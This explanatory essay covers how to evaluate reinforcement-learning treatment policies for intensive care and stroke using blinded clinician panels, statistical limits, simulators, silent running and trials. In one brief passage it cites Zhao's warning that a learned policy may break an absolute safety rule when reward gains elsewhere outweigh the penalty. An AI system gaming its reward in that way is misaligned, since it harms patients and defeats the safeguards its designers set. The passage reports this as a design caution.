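Low agreement may mean that clinicians are guessing or that more than one treatment is acceptable. In *An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis* (Barbaric, Benseler and colleagues, 2026), three rheumatologists recommended treatments for ten children with arthritis and rated a language model's recommendations. No two rheumatologists chose the same treatment in more than one case, yet they rated the model's recommendations acceptable for safety 97% of the time and for appropriateness 70% of the time. Barbaric and colleagues warn that agreement on treatments can't by itself distinguish reasonable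 variation from an error by the model.

The readers in the story study agreed on their overall preference only 52% of the time. The researchers attribute this to real differences in taste, partly because most readers' overall choices closely matched their answers on at least one specific quality, such as engagement. This match is evidence that readers weren't answering at random, but they may have picked a favourite first and then rated it higher on the specific qualities.

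An overall score of 50% could come from six indifferent clinicians or from three who strongly favour the policy and three who strongly oppose it. Clinical researchers can better distinguish these explanations by repeating some pairs and asking whether each treatment is acceptable. If clinicians make the same choices again but differ from one another, they probably have firm and conflicting opinions. If they also accept both treatments, their disagreement isn't a reason to reject either policy.

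### Choosing the numbers of raters and cases

Adding raters helps most when clinicians differ from one another, and adding cases helps most when the policy's quality differs between patients. The table compares two situations using the variance formula above.

| Panel | Effective ratings when clinicians differ most (ρ_r = 0.2, ρ_c = 0.1) | Effective ratings when cases differ most (ρ_r = 0.05, ρ_c = 0.3) |
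|---|---|---|
| 6 clinicians, 20 cases | 23 | 35 |
| 12 clinicians, 20 cases | 41 | 46 |
| 6 clinicians, 40 cases | 26 | 54 |
| 6 clinicians, unlimited cases | 30 | 120 |
| Unlimited clinicians, 20 cases | 200 | 67 |

Doubling the number of cases is better in the last column, where even an unlimited number of clinicians judging 20 cases would provide only 67 effective ratings. In the other column, doubling the number of clinicians is better. Radiology studies also show that adding cases can't always make up for having too few readers. In one set of simulations, *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters* reports that doubling the cases halved the error variance but left the variation between readers unchanged. In Hillis and Schartz's example, six radiologists would need 170 patients, but with three radiologists even 2,000 patients wouldn't be enough.

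Researchers can choose the numbers before the study as follows.

1. Decide whether the result should apply to new clinicians, new patients or both.
2. Choose the smallest preference that would matter. Hillis and Schartz generally advise against simply using the difference seen in a pilot study, because the study may then miss a smaller difference that is still clinically important.
3. Calculate how many independent ratings would detect that preference. If δ is its distance from 50%, Lee's formula gives about 2.63/δ² for a 90% chance of detection, and the same formula gives about 1.96/δ² for an 80% chance. A true preference of 65% needs about 117 or 87 ratings, and one of 55% needs about 1,050 or 785.
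4. Estimate the two correlations from a pilot or a similar panel. A small pilot can't measure them well, so try a range of values.
5. Find combinations of clinicians and cases that provide enough effective ratings.
6. Simulate the planned study many times, analyse each simulated set of ratings with the planned model, and count how often it detects the preference.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 65%, 20 clinicians would each need to judge 93 cases, assuming correlations of 0.2 within raters and 0.1 within cases. With 24 clinicians, each would need to judge 42 cases, and with 30 clinicians, 26. With 17 or fewer, no number of cases would be enough. If the correlation within raters were only 0.05, six clinicians judging 78 cases each would be enough.

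When researchers can't recruit enough clinicians, they can limit their conclusions to the clinicians who took part, or call the study exploratory and report the smallest preference it could reliably detect. For six clinicians judging 20 pairs, with correlations of 0.2 and 0.1, that preference is about 80%.

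## What a favourable panel shows about safety, and what other evidence is needed

Even if a panel has enough clinicians and cases, the blinding holds, and the raters clearly prefer the learned policy to the comparator, a hospital can't tell from the preference score whether the policy is safe to use. The score measures how often the policy wins, but not how harmful its recommendations are when it loses. A policy could win 95 of 100 pairs through small improvements and recommend a fatal dose in the other five.

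### Errors that clinicians can see

A favourable result supports the claim that clinicians who treat such patients find the recommendations plausible and prefer them to the comparator's on the cases shown. If the researchers also asked whether each treatment was acceptable, and the raters rejected none, this suggests that the recommendations in those cases contained no gross error.

Even a very small panel can find gross errors. In *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care*, Li, Albert-Smet and Faisal (2020) asked three intensive care consultants to read the records of ten real patients. For each decision, the consultants entered the dose of fluid and vasopressor they would give and how uncertain they were. The researchers then counted the doses that fell outside all three consultants' limits.

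| Source of the dose | Fluid doses outside all limits | Vasopressor doses outside all limits |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded treatment | 13.3% | 3.3% |
| The AI Clinician's model | 10.0% | 23.3% |
| Li and colleagues' policy | 3.3% | 3.3% |

These percentages fit a total of 30 decisions. If there were 30, seven of the vasopressor doses recommended by the AI Clinician's model were outside every consultant's limits. Four of the recorded fluid doses were too, and Li and colleagues suggest that the bedside clinicians may have been responding to something missing from the data. An objection from raters is therefore a good reason to investigate a treatment, but it doesn't prove that the treatment was wrong.

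A larger experiment measured how often doctors stop a dangerous suggestion. It grew out of work on the AI Clinician in which a team defined five scenarios that correspond to likely unsafe decisions, as the University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician* describes. For *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, 38 intensive care doctors each assessed six patients in a simulated ward, with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher who played the nurse. For each patient, the doctors chose doses of fluid and vasopressor, then saw a suggestion that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had written all the suggestions, and two of the six were unsafe because the doses were far too high or far too low.

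The researchers asked the doctors whether they would stop the suggestion if a machine were about to carry it out. The doctors would have stopped 63 of the 76 unsafe suggestions (83%) and 29% of the safe ones. The abstract's figure of 92% for unsafe suggestions also counts cases where a doctor let the suggestion through but asked for a senior opinion. A senior doctor would probably have caught the error, but the doctors also asked for a senior opinion after 36% of the safe suggestions, so a request doesn't show that they had noticed the danger.

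Some of the 13 missed suggestions may reflect disagreement about what is unsafe. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, which covers the same experiment, reports that doctors who tried the cases beforehand agreed with the safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time. But the unsafe doses were extreme, so doctors would presumably miss subtler errors more often.

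### How much harm 20 clean cases can hide

Suppose the raters find no unacceptable recommendation in 20 cases, which the researchers drew independently and at random from the patients the policy would treat. If the policy's true rate of unacceptable recommendations is π, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − π)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the general solution, in which α is 0.05 for a 95% limit:

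$$\pi_u = 1-\alpha^{1/n}$$

If a panel finds no unacceptable recommendations in 20 cases, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of such recommendations is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. A policy that makes an unacceptable recommendation in one decision out of seven could therefore still produce 20 cases without one.

| Clean cases | Upper 95% limit on the rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
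| 20 | 14% |
| 45 | 6.4% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If an event never appears in n cases, 3/n is a good approximation of the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate when n is more than about 30. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* says regulators require this "rule of three" when a suspected side effect never appeared in a drug's trials. To exclude a rate of 1 in 1,000, a panel would need to review about 3,000 cases without seeing the event. At three minutes per case, that would take one clinician 150 hours.

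A panel of 20 cases is much more likely to include common errors than rare ones. If a policy makes a dangerous recommendation in 20% of decisions, the chance that none of the 20 cases includes one is only 1%. That chance rises to 36% if the rate is 5%, and to 82% if it is 1%.

The limit is also higher for any smaller group of patients. If only five of the 20 patients were in shock, the upper limit for patients in shock would be 45%. And when each case is a single decision, the limit applies to each decision rather than each patient, who may face many decisions. If each patient has 20 hourly decisions and errors occur independently, an error rate of 14% per decision would expose 95% of patients to at least one error, and a rate of 1 in 1,000 would expose about 2%. If the errors cluster in a few patients, fewer patients are affected but each receives several bad recommendations.

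Carter and Woolson warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless because a small study found no harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. In a panel, clinicians look for harm only by reading a short chart, and nobody follows the patient afterwards.

### Six raters still see only 20 patients

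If six clinicians each rate the same 20 cases and never object, n in the formula is 20, not 120, because n is the number of opportunities the policy had to make an error. Using 120 would give a limit of 2.5%, which is too low. Extra ratings of the same cases don't increase n at all, whereas for a preference score the design effect described earlier only reduces their value.

Extra raters do make it more likely that the panel will recognise an error when it sees one. If the panel flags a proportion s of unacceptable recommendations, the limit becomes

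$$\pi_u=\frac{1-\alpha^{1/n}}{s}$$

With one rater who catches 83% of errors, the limit for 20 clean cases is about 17%. With a perfect panel it is 14%, so adding raters cannot lower it below that.

Researchers also need a rule for combining the raters' answers. Suppose six raters judge independently, and each rejects 83% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones, as in the simulated ward. If one objection is enough to flag a recommendation, the panel will flag 87% of the safe ones. If four objections are needed, the panel will flag 93% of the unsafe ones and only 6% of the safe ones. Real raters would do worse, because clinicians with similar training tend to miss the same things. It is best to fix the rule in advance, and to discuss any recommendation that even one rater considers dangerous.

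### Cases chosen by disagreement give no limit

All these limits assume that researchers drew the cases at random from the patients of interest, but panels usually review cases where the two policies disagree. Suppose the policies disagree in 10% of states and a panel finds no errors in 20 randomly chosen disagreements. Researchers can then say that the error rate among disagreements is probably below 14%. The sample gives them no information about the other 90% of states, where both policies may be making the same mistake, so the policy's overall error rate could still be as high as 91%. If the researchers picked only the largest disagreements, they can't put a limit on the error rate among the rest.

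The Delphic panel does not support a limit of this kind. Pace and colleagues used synthetic patients selected by disagreement, and they asked which option was better but not whether either was unacceptable.

Researchers can use a computer to search for rare errors. They write rules that define dangerous recommendations, such as a large increase in the vasopressor dose for a patient whose blood pressure is already high, and check the policy's recommendations for every patient in a large set of records. If 3,000 independent patients produce no violations of a rule, the rate of that error is probably below 1 in 1,000 patients. Clinicians on the panel can help write the rules and judge borderline cases, but the search will miss any danger the rules don't cover.

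If a rule is absolute, the system should also enforce it directly. Zhao warns against relying on a large negative reward for this, because the algorithm may learn a policy that breaks the rule when gains elsewhere outweigh the penalty.

### What the raters never see

A panel case usually ends at one decision, but a policy treats patients for hours or days. If it recommends 500 mL of fluid every four hours, a rater may find each dose acceptable, even though the patient would receive 6 litres over two days. Researchers could show raters a whole series of recommendations, but would then have to simulate the patient's response to the earlier ones, which can introduce errors.

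Synthetic cases can also underrepresent some kinds of patients. If the generator rarely produces patients with both septic shock and kidney failure, the panel will rarely test the policy on them, however many cases the raters read.

A panel records no patient outcomes, so raters never find out whether they were right. They can all agree and still be wrong, and the panel's data would not show the mistake.

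This is most likely when the raters share the habits, good or bad, of the clinicians in the records. When practice varies as widely as it did in the simulated ward, raters have grounds to reject only the most extreme doses.

### How independent clinicians' judgement is

Clinicians compare treatments without using the reward, so they should be able to catch a policy that has learned to exploit it.

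In Rhee's stroke study, the policy chose among six combinations of statins and drugs that prevent blood clots, using the records of 44,894 patients. The main outcome was a disability score three months after the stroke, from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). Rhee estimated the policy's gain over physicians by fitting a model of long-run reward, first with the raw score and then after subtracting the disability predicted from each patient's condition on admission.

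| Reward | Estimated gain over physicians | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Disability at three months | 0.0069 | 0.048 |
| The same, with a penalty for early deterioration | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Both parts adjusted for initial prognosis | 0.0025 | 0.29 |
| Disability at one year | 0.0133 | 0.001 |
| Disability at one year, adjusted for initial prognosis | −0.0004 | 0.84 |

Two hypothetical patients illustrate the adjustment. One has a severe stroke and a predicted score of 4, but ends with a 3. The other has a mild stroke and a predicted score of 1, but ends with a 2. The raw reward, roughly the score divided by −6, is −0.50 for the first patient and −0.33 for the second, so the second patient's treatment looks better. The adjusted reward is 0.17 for the first patient, who did better than expected, and −0.17 for the second, who did worse. In the registry, patients' condition on admission predicted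 about 70% of the variation in the outcome, so most of the variation in the raw reward reflected how ill they were to begin with.

A standard sensitivity check did not detect the bias, because the check covers variables missing from the data and here the bias came through the reward itself. The check calculates how strongly a hidden variable would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain the gain. For the gain of 0.0101, the result was a factor of about 18, which looked very reassuring despite the bias.

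The gains were also tiny. One point on the disability scale is worth 0.167 in reward, so a gain of 0.0101 is about 0.06 of a point. The adjustment may have removed some real benefit, at most 27% by Rhee's estimate, but the effect would still be very small if that were restored. The hospitals in the registry already followed guidelines closely, which left little room for improvement, so the result doesn't show that such policies can't help elsewhere.

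A panel would have avoided this bias, since raters wouldn't have calculated a disability reward. But it might not have exposed the false gain. Of the policy's disagreements with physicians, 57% involved whether to prescribe a statin alongside the other drugs. Raters would often have been choosing between two reasonable prescriptions, and could have preferred the policy's even if it made no patient better off.

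Clinicians' judgement is independent of the reward but only partly independent of the records. Clinicians learned what to expect by treating patients under the same practice that produced the records, so their experience can be confounded too, even though they know why sicker patients get more treatment. Their approval is most informative when they had no part in designing the reward and can recognise the policy's possible faults from experience.

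### Treatments that the records barely contain

Clinicians can also judge a treatment that almost no one in the records received, whereas off-policy methods have to rely on an assumption about it, and that assumption can decide the result.

ICU-Sepsis is a widely used test environment built from intensive care records, with 713 patient states and 25 treatments. Only about one in eight combinations of state and treatment occurred more than 20 times, the minimum for estimating what follows. For the rest, the default rule gives the treatment the average effect of the common treatments in that state. An optional rule makes any such treatment fatal. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) compares the survival rates that policies achieve under each rule.

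| Policy | Rare treatments work like the average | Rare treatments are fatal |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.780 | 0.008 |
| Clinicians | 0.782 | 0.416 |
| CQL | 0.785 | 0.762 |
| Best policy that uses only common treatments | 0.875 | 0.875 |

Under the first rule, choosing treatments at random is almost as good as the clinicians' choices. Under the second, nearly every patient treated at random dies, because a random policy almost always picks a rare treatment at some point in the stay. The clinicians' survival rate falls to 0.416 because they used at least one rare treatment in 48% of stays.

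Neither rule gives the true survival rate, so Alif and colleagues recommend reporting the range between them. The lower end is valid whatever effect the rare treatments have. The upper end is valid if they are no better than the common ones. Without that assumption, the random policy's survival rate could be as high as 0.997. One policy is clearly better than another only if its lowest value is above the other's highest. Among comparisons involving at least one policy that used rare treatments, 46% met this condition with the assumption and 6.6% without it.

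These ranges don't account for hidden confounders. Alif and colleagues could check their conclusions against the truth in the sepsis simulator that Pace and colleagues used. With full patient information, 7.5% of the comparisons that seemed settled were wrong. The share was 43.7% when they hid diabetes and 9.8% when they hid both diabetes and glucose.

Any panel of intensive care doctors would reject the random policy after a few cases. But a preference can't narrow the range for a more plausible policy, because it doesn't include an estimate of how much survival would change. Tang and Wiens (2023), in *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*, propose asking clinicians for that estimate. For each recorded decision, a clinician predicts the outcome if the patient had received a different treatment. In the simplest version, for a single decision, the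 policy's value is

$$\hat v=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\,r_i+\sum_{a\ne a_i}\pi(a\mid s_i)\,g_i(a)\right]$$

where a_i is the treatment patient i received, r_i is the recorded outcome and g_i(a) is the clinician's prediction for treatment a.

This would help in the earlier example of 100 invented patients, where 80 received fluids only and 20 also received a vasopressor. The new policy favoured the vasopressor, and one more death among the 20 would have lowered its estimated survival from 79.5% to 75%. Suppose clinicians predict that 80% of the fluids-only patients would have survived with a vasopressor, and that 75% of the vasopressor patients would have survived on fluids only. The estimate is again 79.5%, but one more death among the 20 now lowers it only to 78.6%.

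However, the estimate now depends on the clinicians' predictions being accurate. If they had predicted 90% survival with a vasopressor for the 80 patients, the estimate would have risen to 86.7%. More predictions of the same kind would make this wrong estimate look more precise.

Researchers shouldn't simply add the predictions to the data as extra patients, because the kinds of patients that clinicians annotated would then look too common. In Tang and Wiens' sepsis simulations, the typical error in a policy's estimated value was 0.128 with this approach, compared with 0.113 for ordinary importance sampling. Their method reduced the error to 0.013 when the predictions were correct on average.

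That result required predictions of what would happen if the new policy also made all the later decisions, which few clinicians could provide. When the predictions instead assumed that ordinary care would follow, the error was 0.070, and a statistical correction reduced it to 0.028. Tang and Wiens generated all the predictions by computer, so the experiments don't show how accurate real clinicians would be. Making the predictions could also take a lot of work, since a complete set for 100 patients, with 20 decisions each and four possible treatments, would need 6,000.

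### Testing whole courses of treatment

A simulator can test what happens when a policy makes one decision after another. In *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested policies for adjusting a ventilator this way on 98 "digital twins", which are computer models of the heart and lungs with different starting values, such as lung stiffness. They drew these values from ranges they had calibrated with patient data from a hospital in Aachen.

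Each policy had to keep blood oxygen and carbon dioxide within safe limits without letting airway pressure rise too high. The table compares each policy's success with its score from an off-policy method.

| Policy | Off-policy score | Met all the safety limits |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.46 | 43.9% |
| BCQ, which stays close to recorded treatments | 0.63 | 41.8% |
| CQL | 0.79 | 34.7% |
| Yu and colleagues' new version of CQL | 0.87 | 48.0% |

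CQL had a much better off-policy score than the clinicians but met the safety limits less often. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that off-policy scores can be a poor guide to how a policy will behave in use. But the two measures had different aims, because the off-policy score rewarded survival and improvements in severity and lung pressure, while the test on the twins checked particular limits.

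The new policy came first on both measures, but its lead over the clinicians on the digital twins amounts to about four of the 98, and it failed to meet the limits more than half the time. Digital twins are therefore better suited to finding a dangerous policy than to proving one safe. They can also mispredict how patients respond to treatment, so researchers should first test them against real records, as Cornish and colleagues did.

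A clinician panel and a set of digital twins can complement each other. The twins use a physical model to predict where a course of treatment leads, and clinicians can review the courses with the worst predicted outcomes for signs of an error in the policy or the model.

### Doctors' responses, silent running and trials

Most hospitals would use a treatment policy to advise doctors, who could reject its recommendations. If a policy makes unacceptable recommendations 14% of the time and doctors reject 83% of those, about 2.4% of decisions would still lead to an unacceptable treatment. The real figure could be higher, because busy doctors may check less carefully than volunteers in a simulation, or lower, if doctors adjust the recommended dose instead of accepting it.

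The simulated ward also revealed influences that a panel leaves out. The doctors changed their prescription in 46% of cases after seeing the AI's suggestion. In one unsafe case per doctor, the nurse made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind, and persuaded two junior doctors to let through a suggestion they had first stopped. Doctors looked at the AI screen more when the suggestion was unsafe, but they paid no more attention to the explanations on it, so explanations may be a weak safeguard. The doctors all came from one hospital group and made a single decision per patient, without the usual time pressure.

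The next step is to run the policy silently. It receives live hospital data and stores its recommendations where the treating clinicians can't see them. Li and colleagues called their test "shadow mode", but they used old records. Live data can expose practical faults, such as a laboratory result that arrives two hours late or a weight entered in the wrong units. Silent running also provides a steady supply of real cases for automatic safety checks, and researchers can give a random sample of them to a blinded panel. Silent running can't show how the policy would affect patients, because every outcome follows from the treatment the clinicians chose.

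Only a study in which the policy influences care can measure its effect on patient outcomes. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* cites an alert system for kidney injury that performed well on past data and then made outcomes worse in real use. A randomised trial compares patients whose doctors see the policy's advice with patients whose doctors don't, so it measures the combined effect of the policy, the doctors and the way they work together.

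Such a trial would need about 2,900 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in septic shock mortality from 40% to 35%. If none of the roughly 1,450 patients in the policy group suffered a particular harm, the upper limit on its rate would still be 0.2%. Only monitoring after the hospital has adopted the policy can detect rarer harms.

Few policies have come this far. Yu and colleagues cite a survey that found only retrospective evaluations of reinforcement learning for critically ill patients.

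### The panel's place on the evidence ladder

Zhao's *Evidence Ladder*, published in September 2026, arranges the evidence for a healthcare policy on six rungs. Evidence on a higher rung doesn't replace the evidence below it. The first rung is formulation, which means checking that the states, treatments and reward make clinical sense. The second is identification, which means checking whether the records can support the comparison. The remaining rungs are estimation of the policy's value, stress testing, prospective study, and monitoring over the policy's lifetime.

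Clinician panels, which Zhao doesn't give a separate rung, fit best under stress testing because their main strength is finding recommendations that experts consider wrong. Clinicians can also help with formulation, for example by pointing out that a four-hour interval is too long for adjusting a vasopressor. A panel of practising doctors rating last week's cases still isn't a prospective study, because nobody's care changes. The table shows which evidence can fill the gaps a panel leaves.

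| What the panel leaves open | Evidence that can help | Rung |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden reasons for past treatments | Sensitivity analysis, and a reward adjusted for prognosis | Identification and stress testing |
| The effect of rare treatments | Ranges under different assumptions, and clinicians' predictions of outcomes | Estimation |
| Rare dangerous recommendations | Automatic checks on thousands of patients | Stress testing |
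| The effect of a whole course of treatment | Simulators and digital twins | Stress testing |
| Real patients and faulty data | Silent running | Prospective study |
| How doctors respond to the advice | A simulated ward, then supervised use | Stress testing, then prospective study |
| Patient outcomes | A randomised trial | Prospective study |
| Changes in patients or practice | Continued monitoring | Lifetime monitoring |

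Researchers don't need to complete every row before they run a panel. A panel is cheap enough to run early, so they can use it to reject a bad policy before anyone builds a hospital system around it.

### A reporting checklist

Zhao proposes that every study include an "evidence card", which records what the researchers established, what they assumed and the highest rung they reached. For a study with a blinded panel, the report should include:

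1. The comparator, the exact question, and whether raters could declare a tie or call both treatments unacceptable.
2. The number of raters, their specialties and experience, and any part they played in developing the policy.
3. The source of the cases, the selection rule, and the share of decisions and patients for which the policies disagree.
4. The facts available to each policy and to the raters, and any rounding or editing of the recommendations.
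5. How the researchers hid the sources and ordered the options, and how often raters could guess which was which.
6. The anonymised ratings for each rater and case, including ties and unanswered questions.
7. An interval for the preference that allows for differences between raters and between cases, and a statement of which clinicians and patients it applies to.
8. The number of unacceptable recommendations among randomly sampled patients, with the upper limit on their rate, overall and for the sickest patients.
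9. The off-policy estimates, their effective sample size, and how they change with the reward and the assumptions about rare treatments.
10. The highest rung that the policy has reached, and the result that would make the researchers abandon it.
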